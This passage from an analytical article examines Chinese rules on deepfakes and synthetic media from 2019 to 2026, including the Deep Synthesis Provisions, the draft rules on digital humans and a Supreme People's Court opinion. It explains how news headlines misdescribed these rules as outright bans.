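As a result, a lot of synthetic video circulates without labels. In early June 2026, after several enforcement campaigns, OCPL still found many clearly AI-generated videos unlabelled on WeChat and on Rednote, a social network. One campaign removed 960,000 items of various kinds in two months, while Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day. Platforms also mistakenly label human work as AI-generated, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that their work is human.

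How the authorities respond to the violations they catch is better evidence of whether there is a ban than poor compliance, since governments also fail to enforce real bans. The Measures require platforms to add a notice to unlabelled content, and OCPL concludes that regulators mainly try to keep violations within a tolerable range. For rumours and impersonation, the authorities remove the material and may punish the person who made it.

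## How headlines came to say that China banned deepfakes

More than three years before the Provisions took effect, journalists were already writing that China had banned deepfakes. In April 2019, for example, Biometric Update published *China amends law to ban deepfakes as ValidSoft exec proposes biometric detection*, about a clause on fabricated likenesses in the draft Civil Code. The article's second paragraph gives the rule, which barred people from using digital forgeries to infringe others' portrait rights. A face swap made with the subject's consent does not infringe those rights, so the clause would not have banned it. The headline was also premature, because lawmakers had only revised a draft, and the code did not take effect until January 2021.

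Later coverage often followed the same pattern, with a ban in the headline and the conditions a sentence or two below it.

### Two rules in 2019

The 2019 audiovisual rules banned the use of AI for fake news and required labels on other synthetic audio and video. AFP's *China bans 'fake news' created with AI, bots* (2019) kept to the actual ban. The agency added that people now used "fake news" for anything from a mistake to a parody, which suggests the rule might be applied broadly.

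Other writers conflated the two rules. Nelson (2019), in *China Criminalizes Publishing Deepfakes or Fake News Without Disclosure*, relayed a Reuters report that described the ban and the labelling rule separately, but its headline suggests that fake news was allowed if labelled, when it was banned either way. The Forbes headline "China Bans Deepfakes In New Content Crackdown" made the opposite mistake by applying the ban on fake news to deepfakes in general.

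Robitzki's *China Makes Deepfakes Illegal*, on the technology site Futurism, explained almost at once that the rules only concerned deepfakes whose makers did not disclose that they were fake. But its subheading introduced a different error, that failing to disclose a fake "is now a criminal offense". The Reuters report, as Nelson relayed it, said more cautiously that breaking the rules "could be considered a criminal offense". Still, in January 2023 Quartz (2023) reported that China had made undisclosed deepfakes a criminal offence at the start of 2020.

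Regulators issued these rules, and in China only a law passed by the national legislature can create a crime, so they could not make deepfakes a crime. Someone who used a deepfake to commit fraud could go to prison for fraud. If the only thing wrong with a clip was a missing label, the platform had to stop transmitting it until it had one.

### December 2022: bans with conditions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) posted the Provisions online at 9:19 on a Sunday evening, according to the timestamp on an English version of its web page, *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022). The Register, a British technology site, reported on them the next day, and Slashdot's *China Bans Deepfakes Created Without Permission Or For Evil* brought that report to a wider audience.

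This headline describes a ban with two conditions, and both have some basis. "For evil" is a joking reference to the activities forbidden by Article 6. "Without permission" is roughly right about Chinese law, but the consent requirement was already in the Civil Code, and the Provisions only make companies prompt their users to get consent. JURIST's *China prepares to crack down on deepfakes* (2022) had made the same mistake nearly a year earlier, when it described the January 2022 draft as prohibiting deepfakes made without permission. The Register's report also pointed out that the rules seemed to expect wide use of synthetic humans, for instance in chatbots.

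The most accurate of the "ban" headlines is probably The Record's *China to ban deepfakes that aren't properly labeled*. It is still incomplete, because a label is not enough if the person shown never agreed to the deepfake. The article also mentions that an image generator from the Chinese company Baidu filtered out political leaders and sensitive places such as Tiananmen Square. This supports the narrower claim that people in China cannot make certain political deepfakes with mainstream tools, though the filter was in place before the Provisions took effect.

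Ars Technica, an American technology site, also emphasised labels. *China bans AI-generated media without watermarks* (Edwards, 2022) covers all AI-generated media, as the Provisions do. The subheading, on rules that "aim to spur growth and ban deception", summarises the Provisions better than the headline does.

### How the conditions dropped out

Some of the conditions disappeared as one outlet retold another's story. ForkLog's *China bans deepfakes that threaten national security* (2022) linked to The Register's report and gave both of that report's conditions in its opening sentence, but the headline left out the one about consent.

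Edwards also credited The Register. HITB's *China bans AI-generated media without watermarks*, a repost of his article, kept the headline and opening but dropped the subheading about growth. PetaPixel's *China Bans AI-Generated Images That Don’t Have Watermarks* (2022), on a photography site, narrowed the subject to images and kept the watermark condition. Giant Freakin Robot's *AI Generated Media Now Being Banned* dropped both the condition and the country. The article still explained that platforms would warn or suspend people who did not follow the rules, so it must have been possible to follow them.

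Retelling does not explain every case. ChannelNews' *China First Country To Ban Deepfakes* came out on the day the Provisions took effect, and the only source it named was the CAC. The article's first sentence is narrower than the headline. It describes a ban on using deepfakes to spread harmful news or to impersonate people without consent, and the article then says that deepfakes must carry a clear watermark. "First" is also doubtful, because China had banned AI-made fake news three years earlier. The headline writer probably used "ban" to shorten the story, since there is no short word for requiring labels, identity checks and a prompt about consent.

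Specialists also described the rules as a ban. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, published a notice introducing an article in which its director of strategy, Helen Toner, commented on the rules. According to the notice, the new provision banned media from using algorithms to generate "fake news, disinformation, and deepfakes". Of these three, the Provisions forbid only fake news in its own right.

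Many outlets described the Provisions accurately. Reuters' *China's rules for "deepfakes" to take effect from Jan. 10* (2022) called them rules, and AFP's *China moves to regulate deepfake technology* (2023) described them as regulation. The headline of Fortune's *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?* (2023) added that labelling was now the law in China. PC Gamer's *China clamps down on deepfakes with new regulations* and The Daily Beast's *China Issues New Dictate Cracking Down on Deepfake Technology* are also accurate, though they sound harsher, because a government can crack down on something without banning it. The same is true of Tech Monitor's description of the Provisions as one of the world's strictest laws on deepfakes, which Practice Source's *China has just implemented one of the world’s strictest laws on deepfakes* repeated.

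Only a proper count would show how common "ban" was. Other outlets reprint stories from news agencies such as Reuters and AFP, so the accurate version may well have reached more people.

### Errors about consent and watermarks

Quartz avoided the word "ban" in its opening, and one of its subheadings was "Why not ban deepfakes entirely?", which implies that China had not. But it also said that companies must get people's consent before making deepfakes of them, whereas Article 14 makes users responsible for getting that consent.

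If a face-swapping company had to get the consent itself, it would need to track down everyone whose photograph a user uploaded, and few such apps could stay in business. Quartz suggested that the burden of the new rules might lead apps to shut down. Instead, companies registered thousands of deep synthesis algorithms over the next three years, although most of these probably had nothing to do with deepfakes. Quartz's version is correct when a company picks the face itself, as in the Chongqing case, but the duty to get consent then comes from the Civil Code.

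Ars Technica illustrated its article with an AI-generated picture of China's flag. According to the caption, AI-generated images without watermarks would be illegal in China after January 10, 2023. This is partly right, because Article 16 requires a hidden mark on everything that users make with a deep synthesis service. But the company that runs the service must add the mark, and the Provisions do not make an image illegal if the company fails to do so. A visible label is required only where the public might be misled.

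### AFCEA's case that the law is "fake"

*China's Deep Fake Law Is Fake*, from AFCEA, an American association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, takes almost the opposite view to the "ban" headlines. It mainly argues that China regulated harmful synthetic content but has not applied the rules adequately.

The article misstates the law. It quotes a prohibition on "destroying social stability" and "upsetting social order", but this wording comes from the January 2022 draft, and the final Article 6 does not mention social stability. The article also treats the draft's fines as law, though the CAC removed them before issuing the Provisions. And it says the general principles criminalise conduct, when Article 6 refers to conduct that other laws already prohibit, much of which is not criminal.

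The argument about enforcement is unaffected by this and has decent evidence. OCPL was still finding many unlabelled AI videos on large Chinese platforms in June 2026, after several campaigns against them.

There is evidence on the other side as well. Bhatia (2026), in *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test*, an article for a company that sells deepfake detection, collected several recent figures from press reports:

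- On September 2, 2026, the CAC reported removing more than 5.61 million items and acting against about 49,000 accounts in a campaign against the misuse of AI.
- ByteDance had removed more than 85,000 videos with unauthorised AI copies of faces or voices since the start of 2026.
- The Guangzhou Internet Court had heard roughly 700 cases of AI face theft in three years.

The CAC's total includes fabricated news and low-quality AI content as well as deepfakes, and it doesn't measure how much stayed online. Still, these numbers make it difficult to argue that China ignores its rules. AFCEA's argument seems strongest on labels and weaker on impersonation, where regulators, platforms and courts have all been active.

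If AFCEA is right, the "ban" headlines exaggerate what happens in practice as well as what the text requires. But poor enforcement doesn't show what the text requires, because a law can ban deepfakes even if no one enforces it.

### The 2026 draft rules on digital humans

The CAC's proposal on digital virtual humans could easily have led to more "ban" headlines. The CAC released it on April 3, 2026, according to Han Kun's list of new rules for that month, under the title 数字虚拟人信息服务管理办法(征求意见稿), roughly "Measures for the Administration of Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comment)".

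The draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, a personality or the ability to interact. A real person or a computer may control the figure. In *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a lawyer's guide for retailers, 黄春林 counts both cartoon mascots and copies of real performers as digital humans, and lists marketing, customer service and livestreaming as uses. Many of these figures are not deepfakes, because they do not imitate a real person.

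Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* notes that the draft would apply to services offered to the public in China and prohibit generating or spreading certain content. Most of the other duties resemble those in the Provisions. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* mentions security assessments, algorithm filing and stronger data protection.

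Chinese state media did not call the draft a ban. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026), in China Daily, says the draft aimed to promote the industry's "healthy and standardized development". *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026), in Science and Technology Daily, makes a smaller mistake: its headline implies that the rules are final, though its first sentence calls them a draft. The consultation closed on May 6, and no final version seems to have followed, so the draft does not yet bind anyone.

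### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

The court's guidelines of September 7, 2026 are already final. They are a 24-article "opinion" on how to try disputes involving AI (最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见). According to the court's announcement, China has no dedicated AI law yet, and the opinion makes full use of existing laws such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law.

Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation and creates no new law, although judges will take it seriously. Under the opinion, someone who sues over harm from AI generally has to show that the defendant was at fault, unless the law provides otherwise. Bhatia notes that the announcement gives no effective date for the opinion.

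According to Bhatia, a claim that China had "banned" voice cloning without consent soon circulated widely, and reports that called the opinion a ban overstated it. Bhatia names none of those reports, so it's hard to tell how widespread they were. CNA's *China's top court posts guidelines on deepfakes, AI disputes* (2026) had an accurate headline. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026) came closer to describing a ban, reporting that the document "prohibits" the unauthorised digital resurrection of the dead. But in the wording CCTV News published, the rule only lets close relatives sue over harm to the dead person's name, likeness or reputation.

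In the afternoon, Xinhua reported in English that making or sharing a recognisable replica of a person without consent "can infringe" their rights. By the evening, it had changed this to "constitutes an infringement". The second version sounds more like a ban, but it is also closer to the Chinese, which uses 构成 ("constitutes").

Both stories said that people cannot "create or distribute" such replicas. In the text on the court's website, creating a replica of a voice is enough to break the rule, but for a face somebody must also use or publish the replica. Bhatia explains this difference well, but a table in the same article shortens the rule to a duty not to generate a recognisable replica without consent.

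Article 8 of the opinion, on injunctions, comes closest to a ban. A court official gave China Youth Daily the example of someone whose face has been swapped into fabricated sexual content. If waiting would cause harm that is hard to repair, the victim can ask a court to order the user to stop and the platform or AI company to take measures. The victim has to provide evidence, and the order addresses the infringement of that person's rights.

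"China bans voice cloning without consent" would be a fair rough summary of Chinese law, but the rule was not new in September 2026. The Civil Code has protected voices since 2021, and the Beijing Internet Court applied that protection to an AI-generated voice in April 2024.
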